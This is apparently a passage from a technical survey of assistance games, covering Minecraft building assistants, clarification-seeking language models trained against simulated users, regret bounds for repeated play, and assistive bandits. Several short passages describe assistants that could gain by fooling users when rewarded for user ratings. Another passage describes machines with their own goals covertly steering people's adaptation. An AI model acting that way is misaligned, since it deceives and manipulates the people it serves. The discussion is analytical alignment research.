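Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant roughly the way companies begin to train chatbots. It first learned to predict human moves from 10,000 simulated games with the blueprint removed, then to imitate the expert who had assisted in the recordings. With the piKL human, this assistant built 2.9% of the house and reduced the human's actions from 245 to 241, while AssistanceZero built 26% and reduced them to 179.

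The comparison is slightly unfair to imitation, because the expert had assisted in only nine recorded games. It also leaves out reinforcement learning from human feedback, the later stage of chatbot training in which people compare pairs of responses. Laidlaw and colleagues omitted it because it is hard to judge whether one Minecraft move, such as a step to the left, was more helpful than another, such as a step up.

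In the human study, 16 people each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation-trained assistant, once with the AssistanceZero assistant and once with a human expert who couldn't see the blueprint. The order of these four rounds varied between participants, because people get faster at a house they have built before. Nobody told them which assistant they had.

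On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they worked alone. They were especially impressed by how it handled corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

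### What was solved

AssistanceZero finds an approximate best response to one fixed model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues don't prove how close it comes to the true best response. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* says that their method works well in experiments but that optimal learning is still an open problem.

The mug example became a game because the human might act differently once she knew how the robot interpreted her actions. The Minecraft training removes this possibility by assumption. The human model doesn't reason about what the assistant believes, and its policy stays the same however the assistant interprets its actions. The assistant's interpretation still depends on that policy, so the dependence runs in only one direction.

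Formally, the assumption is that her policy depends only on the state and her objective. Laidlaw and colleagues cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form, but this doesn't seem to hold in general. Suppose she wants one of four drinks and can nod or shake her head twice before the robot starts. Two gestures are enough to identify the drink if the second adds to what the first conveyed. But if gestures don't change the state, a policy that depends only on the state and the drink has to use the same rule for both, and the robot could not always be certain which drink she wants. To do better, she has to keep track of what the robot already knows, which is why Lazarski and Fernández Fisac include its belief in her policy.

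Laidlaw and colleagues gave their imitation models a memory of the game because it improved the predictions. A model with memory can learn some teaching behavior if the recorded players taught the human expert helping them. But it can only copy how those players treated the expert, not work out how they would treat AssistanceZero.

The recordings give only weak evidence of how much this matters for real players. A model trained on the assisted games predicted assisted players slightly better than a model trained on the solo games did (2.06 against 2.15), so people may behave a little differently when they have help. Training on both sets improved the predictions more than matching the situation did, which suggests that the shortage of data was the bigger problem. The human study can't settle the question, because each participant built only one house with each assistant and had little time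 to learn how it reacted.

### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues ended their paper by proposing to train language models in the same way. Messages would replace block placements, and the hidden objective would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the human, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, because its reward would depend on a task it had not fully seen. It would also gain less by fooling the user, because the judge would know the real task. For a programming assistant, the objective could be a set of tests, some hidden even from the user.

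Several groups have since built parts of this, and some apply assistance games to language models without training them. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, argue that people don't enter a conversation with a fixed objective from a known list. Someone may ask for cake ingredients, then decide on a vanilla cake for twelve, and later remember that it can't contain dairy. In their version of the game, θ is a set of goals in plain language that can grow and shrink during the conversation.

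Ma and colleagues' assistant, GOOD, uses a language model to propose sets of goals, discard unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. It acts on the sets that win these comparisons most reliably, and may ask the user about the others. They report better alignment with simulated users in shopping, household and programming tasks than from assistants that don't track goals, but don't claim that the method is optimal. GOOD does not compute how a user should communicate with it. It uses the language model to assess which goals fit the conversation, which amounts to a fixed, implicit model of the user.

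*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) fixes the user's policy explicitly by prompting a language model to answer as a person with a given intention would, so the game becomes a POMDP again. The assistant, REVOIR, keeps a few possible intentions, each with a weight. Before each turn, it simulates the answers it might get to a question, estimates how well it could act after hearing them, and subtracts the effort of asking and answering. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting now.

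The value of acting now depends on whether the user can correct a mistake. Take the robot that thinks tea is 60% likely, and let c be the bother of one exchange of words. Asking first gives a payoff of 1 − c. If the robot makes tea immediately, she has to speak up only in the 40% of cases where she wanted coffee, so the payoff is 1 − 0.4(c + w), where w is the loss from a wasted cup. Asking first is better only if w is more than 1.5 times c. (These numbers are an illustration, not the paper's.)

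REVOIR behaved in this way on ambiguous questions. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, while the other methods tested needed more. Ordinary reasoning models asked for very little clarification when they had more time to think, and seemed to use the time to improve their answer to the question they had assumed was meant.

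In a household planning test, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. However, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and the users in these tests were simulated. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave REVOIR a different user model from the one that simulated the users, which makes the results more convincing than a test against its own assumptions would be.

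Another approach is to avoid inferring the hidden objective. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a programming assistant to write only the predictable parts of the code, so the person reaches the next real decision sooner. This resembles the robot that boils the kettle and sets out both jars, which is useful whatever she wants.

### Training against a simulated user

Other groups train the language model itself. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, pair an assistant with a simulated user who has an ambiguous question, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won. The user knows whether she means the men's team or the women's. The assistant can guess, answer for both teams or ask. Their shared reward is

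$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha\cdot(\text{questions asked}) - \beta\cdot(\text{words in the answer}),$$

and the assistant sees α and β before it starts. For each question, the method samples many conversations and finds the sequence of moves with the best average reward over all the meanings the user might have had. The assistant then trains on good examples of that sequence. Taking the average matters because a blind guess sometimes earns the highest reward by luck.

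The trained assistant asked more questions when the penalty for asking was low, and it adjusted sensibly to values of α and β it had not seen in training. Models that were only given an explanation of the reward did not adjust. The user model is fixed and only the assistant learns, although the paper's title mentions self-play. In assistance-game terms, this is again a best response to one human policy.

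The quality of such an assistant depends on the simulated user, as it did in Minecraft. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by training copies of one small language model with reinforcement learning, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model instructed to play a user. Another had learned to write users' messages from a large collection of real conversations, a method taken from *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025). The simulators and the judges who scored the conversations received a summary of what the user wanted, but the assistant didn't.

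In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the untrained one 51% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the learned simulator to the untrained one 58% of the time. The role-playing simulator's users were too predictable and cooperative, so the assistant trained with them became good at conversations unlike those real people have.

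Larger simulators helped only if they had learned from real users. On a benchmark built from real conversations, assistants trained with learned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters beat the untrained model 68%, 68% and 75% of the time. The advantage of learned simulators over role-playing ones was greatest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and programming, where success depends less on drawing out what the user wants.

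These results agree with the Minecraft comparison and share its limitation. The collected conversations were with older chatbots, so the simulator can't learn from them how users will respond to the new assistant.

Fixed users remain common in the newest work. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) trains customer-service assistants with a simulated customer who sometimes changes her mind or stays vague but never learns. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a user simulator, then freezes it while the assistant learns. Its tests show how much a score can depend on which model plays the user. With GPT-5.6 in that role, the best assistant averaged 32.4 over eight tasks, and the untrained one averaged 19.4. Claude Opus 5 refused to play the user in a persuasion task, so the untrained assistant scored zero there for reasons unrelated to its ability.

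*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users that also rate each of the assistant's replies. If those ratings became the reward, the assistant would be optimizing for the user's opinion of it instead of for θ, and might again gain by fooling her.

### When the simulated user changes too

*EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user change during the assistant's training. A separate AI system reads the conversations, looks for problems and rewrites parts of the setup. For example, if it finds that the user gives away information the assistant was supposed to ask for, it can change the user's instructions or have written rules supply some of her replies. It can also adjust the rewards and training settings.

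On ColBench, a benchmark where the assistant has to discover what a user wants through conversation, a small model trained in this way succeeded on 60% of tasks, compared with 44% for the best earlier method. Most of the improvement probably didn't come from changes to the user's replies. When Cai and colleagues changed only those replies, by mixing rules with a language model, success rose from 20.0% to 21.3%, well within the margin of error.

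This user isn't a player in the assistance-game sense either, because she never looks for the best way to communicate with the assistant she has. Instead, the supervising system changes her to make training more informative.

Cai and colleagues report that Yu and others (2026) train the simulated user together with the assistant, so that the assistant doesn't overfit to one fixed pattern of behaviour. Joint training drops the assumption of a fixed human policy, but it can bring back the problem of competing conventions. Two programs that learn together may settle on a code that works perfectly between them but that no real user would follow, like the reversed convention for paperclips and staples. Designers who train both sides therefore still need data from people to keep the simulated user close to the way people talk.

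## The repeated assistance game: learning to cooperate, and a proven limit on efficient algorithms

Laidlaw and colleagues trained their assistant with a fixed model of the human. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the human and the robot both learn separately over many rounds of the same game. The paper proves that they can develop a workable convention without agreeing on one first, but that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find the best one.

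Suppose a woman wants one of six breakfasts each morning. She can ring a bell once or twice, and a robot that hears the bell brings one of three trays. Tray A satisfies her if she wants breakfast 1, 2, 3 or 4, tray B if she wants 1, 2 or 5, and tray C if she wants 3, 4 or 6. Both players receive 1 if the tray suits her and 0 if it doesn't. (The breakfasts are an illustration and do not come from the paper.)

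In general, the human sees a new objective θ⁽ᵗ⁾ in each round t and acts, the robot sees only her action and replies, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. The objectives can follow any pattern over time, as long as the pattern doesn't depend on how the two have played. Because each round brings a new objective, the robot has to learn how to respond to each of her actions, such as one ring or two, and gains little by working out what she wanted in earlier rounds.

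After each round, the human can work out what every tray would have been worth, because she knows what she wanted. The robot sees only the reward for the tray it brought, so if tray B fails, it doesn't find out whether A or C would have worked. This is still more than the robot gets in most assistance games, where it never sees the reward. A real assistant would need a substitute for this reward, such as a rating from the user after each task.

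To measure how well the two learn, the paper compares them with the best pair of policies in hindsight. Imagine someone who knows all T objectives in advance but has to choose a single pair of policies for the whole run. Assistance regret is a fraction α of what that pair would have earned, minus what the players did earn:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha\,\max_{\pi_H,\pi_A}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H,\pi_A;\theta^{(t)}\big)\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)},\pi_A^{(t)};\theta^{(t)}\big).$$

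If regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero or below, so in the long run the players earn at least the fraction α of the best pair's reward.

### Why even one round is hard to optimise

Let N be the number of objectives, and let M_H and M_A be the numbers of actions open to the human and the robot. There are

$$M_H^{\,N}\cdot M_A^{\,M_H}$$

pairs of policies. With 10 objectives and 4 actions each, that is 268,435,456.

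A planner can ignore most of these pairs, because once it fixes the robot's replies, the human can pick the best action for each objective separately. The planner then has to search only the robot's 4⁴ = 256 policies. Malik and colleagues simplified the kitchen game in the same way. But the number of robot policies also grows exponentially. If the human and the robot have 20 actions each, the robot has 20²⁰ policies, or about 10²⁶.

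The bell example shows why there is no obvious shortcut. Ringing has no value in itself, so the robot's policy is just two trays, one for each signal. The woman gets what she wants if at least one of them suits her. To find the best policy, the robot therefore has to find two sets that cover as many of the six breakfasts as possible.

A natural method, called greedy, is to choose the most useful tray first and then the one that adds the most to it. Tray A covers four breakfasts, and either of the others then adds only one, for a total of five. Trays B and C together cover all six. The greedy method misses this pair because it starts with A, which covers more breakfasts than B or C alone.

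Choosing sets to cover as much as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. Any such problem can be turned into an assistance game like this one, with one signal for each set the robot may choose. The game lasts a single round, so it has none of the long histories that make Dec-POMDPs hard, but finding the best pair of policies is still NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

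The game is easy to solve if the human has few actions, because a planner can then test every robot policy. It is also easy if she has a free signal for every objective, as in the block-building game. It is hard when many objectives have to share a moderately large number of signals.

### Where the 63% comes from

Although the best pair is hard to find, an efficient algorithm can guarantee 1 − 1/e of its reward, or about 63%. This is possible because of submodularity, meaning that each addition to a set helps less as the set grows. For example, tray B covers three breakfasts on its own but adds only one once the robot is using tray A.

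The algorithm first solves an easier problem in which the robot can divide its reply to each signal among several trays, giving them weights that add up to 1. It scores a breakfast by adding the weights of the suitable trays over both signals and capping the sum at 1. Every local maximum of this score is also a global maximum, so standard methods can maximise it quickly. The algorithm then draws one tray for each signal, using the weights as probabilities.

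One solution to the easier problem gives B and C a weight of one half each, for both signals. Every breakfast then scores 1. But if the algorithm draws the trays independently, it draws the same tray for both signals half the time. For any given breakfast, at least one signal gets a suitable tray with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4.

With more signals the loss can be greater. If ten signals each have a one-in-ten chance of getting a suitable tray, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If suitable trays have a total weight of x, the chance is always at least

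$$1-e^{-x}\;\ge\;\Big(1-\frac1e\Big)\min\{1,x\},$$

so the draw preserves at least 63% of the score. The paper uses a more elaborate way of drawing the trays, with the same guarantee, and extends the argument to rewards between 0 and 1.

This guarantee is weak in small games. If each breakfast came up equally often over 600 mornings, the best pair would earn 600, so the guarantee would be 63% of that, or 379. A robot would earn more, 400, by ignoring the bell and always bringing tray A. In a game with 20 signals, where each reply suits a different twentieth of the objectives, a robot that ignored her signals would satisfy her only 5% of the time, so the guarantee would be much more useful.

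### Why no efficient algorithm can promise more

In 1998 Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish coverage problems where some choice of k sets covers everything from those where any choice of k sets covers at most about 63%.

An efficient learning algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% of the best pair's reward would let us tell the two kinds of coverage problem apart. We would turn the coverage problem into a bell game, simulate both players for enough rounds with randomly drawn objectives, and calculate how many objectives each of their policy pairs satisfies. If everything can be covered, the guarantee implies a reasonable chance of finding a pair that satisfies well over 63% of the objectives. If not, no such pair exists, so the test never gives a false positive.

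RP is the class of problems that have a fast randomised test of this sort, which never outputs yes when the answer is no, and has at least some fixed chance of outputting yes when the answer is yes. If the better algorithm existed, every problem in NP would therefore be in RP, so RP would equal NP. Computer scientists think this is very unlikely.

The result rules out any algorithm that takes polynomial time per round and guarantees, for every game, regret that depends polynomially on the size of the game. Algorithms could still do better in particular games, or in most of them. The limit also applies to a single planner who controls both players, so it does not come from their having to learn separately.

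### How two separate learners reach a convention

Another difficulty is that players who learn separately may start with mismatched conventions, as in the office-supplies game, and if both then change policies, their new policies may also be mismatched.

The paper's solution is to have one player change rarely and the other adjust quickly. After each round, the human runs the planning algorithm on all the objectives she has had so far. The algorithm returns a policy for each player, and she follows hers. She doesn't react to the robot's replies.

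The robot can't run the same algorithm because it never sees the objectives. Instead it keeps a separate learning program for each of her actions, and each program learns by trial and error which reply gets the most reward. Suppose she has settled on one ring for breakfasts 1, 2 and 5, all equally common. After one ring, tray A works two times in three, tray B always and tray C never, so the program for one ring learns to choose B. The robot only has to know its own actions and see the reward, without a prior over objectives or a model of how she chooses.

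When her policy changes, one ring may come to mean something else, and the robot has to relearn. The paper bounds the players' regret by

$$R_T^{\alpha}\;\le\;R_T^{\alpha,\text{ext}}(\text{planner})\;+\;R_T^{\text{track}}(\text{robot};\,S)\;+\;\delta T.$$

The first term is the regret the planner would have if it controlled both players. The second is the robot's tracking regret, its loss compared with a robot that always switched to the right policy the moment the human did. S is a limit on how many times she switches, and δ is the small probability that she exceeds it.

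The planner keeps S low in two ways. It uses an optimisation method that often leaves its weights unchanged from one round to the next. It also generates the random numbers for the final draw once, at the start, and reuses them, because new random numbers each round could change the policy even when the weights stayed the same.

If we ignore logarithms and the numbers of actions, she switches about √T times over T rounds, and the robot's tracking regret is about √(T × number of switches), or T^(3/4). Over 10,000 rounds, she switches about 100 times and the regret is about 1,000. Multiplying the number of rounds by 16 halves the average regret per round.

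The players can learn faster if they prepare together. They agree on a code for the robot's policies and, once the objectives are fixed, draw a secret random sequence of human actions. When the human switches, she performs this sequence and then spells out the robot's new policy in the code. The robot no longer has to discover the policy by trial and error, and regret grows only as √T. No algorithm can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

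With four actions each and a million rounds, the secret sequence has 20 actions and the policy takes 4 more. The chance that she ever performs the sequence by accident is less than one in a million. During those 24 rounds, though, she ignores what she wants. The players have also agreed beforehand on how to change conventions, and it is an open question whether they can reach the same rate without that agreement.

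The rates are a poor guide to how soon the players become competent. With four actions each, and still ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term in the T^(3/4) bound is 16 × T^(3/4). This exceeds 63% of the largest possible reward until about 400,000 rounds have passed, so the theorem guarantees nothing before then. Real learning might be much quicker, since the bound covers the worst case and, according to the paper, its dependence on the number of actions may be loose.

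A bigger reservation is that the human has to remember every past objective and run a sophisticated optimisation algorithm, which no real user will do. The result about the robot is more practical, because the inequality holds for any way of choosing her policies that doesn't depend on the robot's replies. If a person's habits are good and change rarely, a robot that learns quickly from rewards can adapt to them.

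### When her objectives react to past play

The guarantee holds only if the objectives are fixed before play starts. If an adversary could choose each objective after seeing how the players had behaved, the players' regret could grow in proportion to T, whatever learning method they used.

The proof uses a game in which the robot has to name the objective and there is one fewer signal than there are objectives. With three objectives and two signals, a fixed pair of policies can convey two objectives perfectly and leave out the rarest, so it succeeds at least two thirds of the time. The adversary can hold the learners to one half. To convey an objective more than half the time, they need a signal that the robot interprets as that objective more than half the time. No signal can meet that condition for two objectives, so the learners can convey at most two of the three this reliably. The third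 gets through at most half the time, and the adversary chooses that one, so regret is at least T/6.

With N objectives and N − 1 signals, regret is at least

$$\frac{N-2}{2N}\,T,$$

which is 0.4T for ten objectives. The paper states this for the full reward of the best pair. By the same numbers, even the 63% guarantee fails once there are five or more objectives, because the best pair then earns at least 0.8 per round, and 63% of 0.8 is just over one half.

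People tire of the breakfast they had yesterday, or come to like what an assistant keeps bringing them, without trying to confuse it. The guarantee doesn't cover such people, though the proof doesn't show that learning with them must fail.

### A helper that never infers the objective

The robot in the repeated game has no model of the human, but it sees the reward. In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, Isa, Burden and Ratliff (2026) study a helper that sees only the other player's actions. It doesn't see the objective she is trying to minimise, or attempt to infer it. One intended application is an exoskeleton, a wearable machine that supports a person's movements. The wearer adapts her walk to save effort, and the machine can measure her movements but not her effort.

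An earlier version of the method makes the idea easy to follow. Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, had people move a computer mouse to a position h while a machine chose a number m. The cost was

$$c(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2,$$

which is lowest when both are 0. The machine starts with a guess about where the lowest point is, say h = 0.2 and m = 0.6, and improves it through pairs of trials.

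In one trial, the machine holds m at 0.6. The person moves to h = 0, the best she can do, and this becomes the machine's new guess for h. In the other trial, the machine moves in step with her, so that m = 0.6 + (h − 0.2) = h + 0.4. Now she can lower m by moving left, although this takes her away from her own best position. She settles at h = −0.2, where m = 0.2, and the machine takes 0.2 as its new guess for m. Repeating the pair of trials brings m to 0.1, then to 0.05, and so on. The machine finds the lowest point without learning the formula for c or any of its values.

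The 2026 algorithm generalises this. Write x for her action and u for the helper's. In each epoch k, the helper picks a matrix L_k from a fixed list and commits to the policy

$$\pi_k(x)=u_{k-1}+\nu_k L_k\,(x-x_{k-1}).$$

She then adapts for a while, and the pair of actions she reaches becomes the starting point for the next epoch. The policy always passes through the previous pair, so she can keep that pair by repeating her action. If she moves to a pair she prefers, the cost falls.

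A poster for the paper, by Isa (2026), also titled *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play*, gives the guarantee as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(z_k)-f^*\big]\;\le\;\rho^k\big(f(z_0)-f^*\big)+\varepsilon_\infty .$$

Here f is her hidden cost, z_k is the pair of actions after k epochs, f* is the lowest possible cost and ρ is a number below 1. The excess cost therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor per epoch, down to a floor ε∞ that depends on how noisily she adapts. If she adapts without noise, there is no floor. The gain ν_k sets how strongly the helper responds to her. A small gain slows progress, and a large one amplifies the noise.

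The guarantee requires the cost to be smooth and to satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under that condition, the cost is steep wherever it is well above its minimum, so she can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global one. The helper's policies must also open up directions in which the cost falls. The breakfast trays meet none of these three assumptions, because the cost has no slope between one tray and another.

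In the 2025 experiments, 80 people played the version in which each player controlled one number, with eight different initial guesses. The screen showed the cost as a circle, which people were told to keep as small as possible. Over ten rounds, the machine's guesses converged on the lowest point and closely followed the simulations. Another 60 people played versions in which one or both players controlled two numbers, with similar results. In the 2026 work, the helper also succeeded with a reinforcement learning program that had to balance a pole on a moving cart.

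The experimenters chose the cost for these participants and let them see it at every moment. Isa and colleagues call this a key limitation. It let the experimenters check the answer, but a person judging her own comfort or fatigue gets a much vaguer signal.

### Whether the robot still needs a model of her

The helper had no prior over objectives, no list of candidate objectives and no estimate of how often the human makes mistakes. That removes many of the errors that mislead a robot in the block-building game. The experiments do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann's result that observation alone can't reveal what someone wants, because the helper does not infer her objective.

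But it still assumes that she moves towards what is good for her. If she were anti-rational, the helper would follow her away from the lowest point just as readily. If she misjudged her own effort, it would settle where the effort felt lowest to her. The assumption is now in the convergence proof instead of the robot's beliefs, but watching her still can't confirm it.

The proof also assumes she responds to the helper's current policy without thinking ahead. In the example, she could do better by exaggerating. If she moves to −0.3 instead of −0.2 while m follows her, the cost of that trial rises from 0.04 to 0.05, but m ends up at 0.1. If she then plays normally, the total cost of this and all later trials falls from 0.08 to 0.06. (I calculated these figures from the experiment's cost function.) So she has the same incentive to teach as the woman who made one paperclip and one staple. Her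 teaching does no harm here, since it brings the machine to the lowest point sooner.

Because the helper hasn't inferred her objective, it finds the best pair of actions for one task and has to start again when the task changes. A robot that had inferred her objective might be able to reuse it. The helper also has to let her experience many poor settings before it finds a good one, which is acceptable for an exoskeleton at walking pace but makes the method useless for a decision that she can make only once.

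A machine with different aims could use similar techniques against her. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (2023) reports related experiments in which people chose their best available actions, yet a machine with its own goals could "outsmart" them by choosing which policy they had to respond to. It did this without estimating their cost functions. She might not be able to tell from her own behaviour that this was happening, because she responds as well as she can to the machine's policy whether or not it shares her aims.

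### When the robot commits first

Isa's helper fixes a policy without announcing it and waits for her to adapt. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) makes this order of play explicit and uses it to infer the objective. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy and shows it to the human. She responds, and the robot learns from her response before choosing its next policy. The objective stays the same throughout, unlike in the repeated game.

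The robot can avoid the problem of competing conventions by committing first. If the robot in the mug example tells the human that it will make coffee when she reaches, she will reach only when she wants coffee. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that if the human always responds optimally, the robot can do no better than commit to its half of an optimal joint plan, and her response completes it. Either player can lead as long as the other adapts, and in the repeated game the human chose the convention and the robot followed.

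The robot still has to find out which plan is optimal, and its choice of policy helps it do so. In one test game, the human and the robot move a cart through a grid of 49 cells to collect three rewards whose locations only the human knows. She steers, and the robot decides which two doors of each cell to unlock, so each policy creates a maze. In ordinary IRL, the robot would watch her in only one maze, where many objectives may explain the same path. Here, it can build a new maze in every episode and see how her path changes.

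If the robot had complete control over where each of her actions led, a single response could identify her reward function, up to changes of scale and starting point that don't affect decisions. Suppose tea is worth 0 to her, cake 1 and coffee some unknown amount. If she is equally willing to take coffee or a 70% chance of cake with tea otherwise, coffee must be worth 0.7. But the robot has to know which chance of cake to offer. If it offered 50%, it would learn only that she prefers coffee. The robot can therefore use the theorem to check a guess in one episode, but it needs some other way to arrive at the guess.

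With less control, the robot can proceed by elimination. It picks a random reward function that fits everything she has done so far, commits to the best policy for it, and adds her response to the evidence. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that the robot's average regret goes to zero, provided she responds optimally, breaks ties at random, and sometimes acts in a way that rules out any reward function that would lead the robot to a bad policy. They give no rate, so the theorem doesn't bound how many episodes this takes.

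A noisily rational human makes it harder to choose a policy even when the robot knows her objective. Suppose she has β = 1 and chooses between a good route worth 3 and a dead end worth 0, averaging about 2.86. If the robot lowers the dead end's value to −1, she enters it less often and averages about 2.93. This change helps her if she starts at the junction but hurts her if she starts in the dead end. Kleine Büning and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that is best from every starting point, which rules out the usual method of solving the problem one state at a time. They offer approximate algorithms.

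In simulations, the robot soon did better by varying its policy than by repeatedly watching the human respond to the same one, whether the human was rational or noisily rational. Seeing the human's path through a new maze was generally more useful than seeing another path through the old one.

All of this assumes that she sees the robot's whole policy before she acts. The policy of a household robot or a language model is not easy to show, unlike the layout of a maze. Kleine Büning and colleagues leave open the more common case in which she sees only what the robot does.

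## Games in which the human also lacks information

In the games so far, the human has known what she wants, and the robot has rarely known anything she didn't. The coordinator in the kitchen game depends on this. It sees everything the two players share, so the only thing hidden from it is θ, which never changes.

Suppose now that the robot has looked in the cupboard and the human hasn't. The coordinator sees neither the human's objective nor the cupboard's contents, so it has to give the robot a rule that specifies an action for each thing the robot might have seen, rather than a single action. With ten possible contents and four actions, it has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 rules to consider for the robot instead of four actions. If the robot keeps seeing new things that the human doesn't, the rules have to take the robot's whole history into account.

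The human is also worse off, because she can no longer work out the robot's belief, as she could in the game Lazarski and Fernández Fisac define. She therefore can't be sure how it will respond to her.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study the general case, in which each player may have private observations in every round. Such a game is computationally equivalent to a two-player Dec-POMDP, so finding an optimal policy pair is NEXP-hard in general.

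### Helping someone who is still learning what she likes

A woman moves to a new city and doesn't know which of four cafés she will like. Each morning she asks a robot to order from one of them. The robot may order from a different one, and she then finds out whether she likes the coffee. The robot sees what she asks for but never learns whether she enjoyed the coffee.

The cafés illustrate a game that *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) introduced. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. Each arm gives reward at its own unknown rate, and the player has to divide her time between trying arms and using the best one found so far. Here θ is the list of rates, and neither player knows it at the start. Regret is the total reward lost by not always using the best arm.

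The robot has no private information in this game, but the human's keeps growing. If each reward is 0 or 1, she could have seen any of 2⁵⁰ (more than a quadrillion) reward sequences after 50 rounds. The coordinator's hidden state would have to include what she has learned as well as θ.

The game would still be easy if the human were ideal. She sees the rewards and everything the robot sees, so she could follow the best known bandit strategy while the robot copied her. The robot is useful only if she learns imperfectly. Chan and colleagues therefore fix her learning strategy and look for the robot's best response. Finding it means solving a POMDP whose hidden state consists of θ and her state of mind.

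The first case is a person who already knows her preferences but sometimes asks for the wrong arm. The robot can just use the arm she has asked for most often. If she picks the better of two arms 60% of the time, the expected total regret never exceeds about 50 times the difference between their average rewards, however long the game lasts. In an ordinary bandit, no strategy keeps regret bounded for every θ.

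Someone who is still learning may never request the best arm, because she hasn't tried it enough. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot can still help if she requests the arm with the highest average so far more often than any other arm. The robot tries every arm on a fixed schedule, infinitely often but at longer and longer intervals, and otherwise uses the arm she has requested most. The scheduled trials make her averages accurate, so the best arm eventually becomes her most frequent request, and the average regret per round goes to zero.

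Without the scheduled trials, the robot can settle on the worse option. Suppose the human is choosing between a familiar café and a new one, and always asks for whichever has the better record. If her first coffee at the new café is bad, she goes back to the familiar one. A robot that assumes she knows her own tastes then keeps ordering from the familiar café, and neither of them ever finds out that the new one is usually better. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen with positive probability, so the average regret does not go to zero.

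### Why a better learner can be harder to help

In a simple strategy called win-stay-lose-shift, she asks for the same arm again if it has just paid out, and for a random different one if it hasn't. On its own, this strategy works poorly, because a single failure makes her leave even the best arm, so she keeps spending a fixed share of her time on worse ones.

When the human is working with a robot, the ideal strategy is to request the same arm again if it just paid out and switch if it didn't. The robot can then infer the last reward from her next request, so it knows everything she knows and can follow the best bandit strategy on her behalf. A more careful learner reveals less. If an arm has paid out eight times in ten, she will sensibly request it again whether or not it paid out last time, so the robot can't tell which happened.

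Chan and colleagues tested this with four arms and 50 rounds, using reinforcement learning to train the robot against a simulated human. When the human played win-stay-lose-shift, the team's average regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. By the paper's figures, this was roughly half the human's regret when playing alone.

They also derive a minimum for how much her requests must reveal. If the robot is to pick a wrong arm with probability at most f(t) at time t, then

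$$I(j^*;\,h_1,\dots,h_t)\;\ge\;(1-f(t))\log_2 N-1,$$

where N is the number of arms and the left side is the mutual information, in bits, between the best arm j* and her requests h. With 16 arms and an error rate of 10%, her requests must carry at least 2.6 bits about which arm is best. No robot, however clever, can get by with less. Across the strategies they tried, those that revealed more in the first five rounds had lower regret with help (a correlation of −0.82). Strategies with less randomness were generally easier to assist.

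A robot can read these signals only if it has the right model of how the human learns. The table shows how much total reward the robot added or removed over the 50 rounds.

| How she learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she is mostly greedy | Robot assumes she knows what she likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly greedy: best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
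| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling: picks each arm as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit: favours arms she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index: close to the best possible | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

The robot that assumed the human already knows what she likes did harm in four cases out of five. The loss of 0.71 in the bottom row comes from a flaw in the training, since a robot that copied her would have lost nothing. The robot that assumed the human was a mostly greedy learner helped all four imperfect learners, which is encouraging, but Chan and colleagues don't explain why that model transfers so well.

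The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift also depends on her being able to make requests without giving up reward. In another version, the robot decides each round whether to use an arm itself or let her use one. Her choices then take effect, so she gives up expected reward if she leaves a good arm just to report one failure. The trained robot first tried arms itself, then let her choose for a while and watched, and finally used the arm she seemed to favour.

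All these humans were simulated, and the world did not change from one round to the next. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) extends the model to people who dislike risk and so may avoid an arm with a high average reward. It makes each arm's variance observable, so the robot learns which rewards the person prefers rather than which arms.

### The off switch when the robot has information of its own

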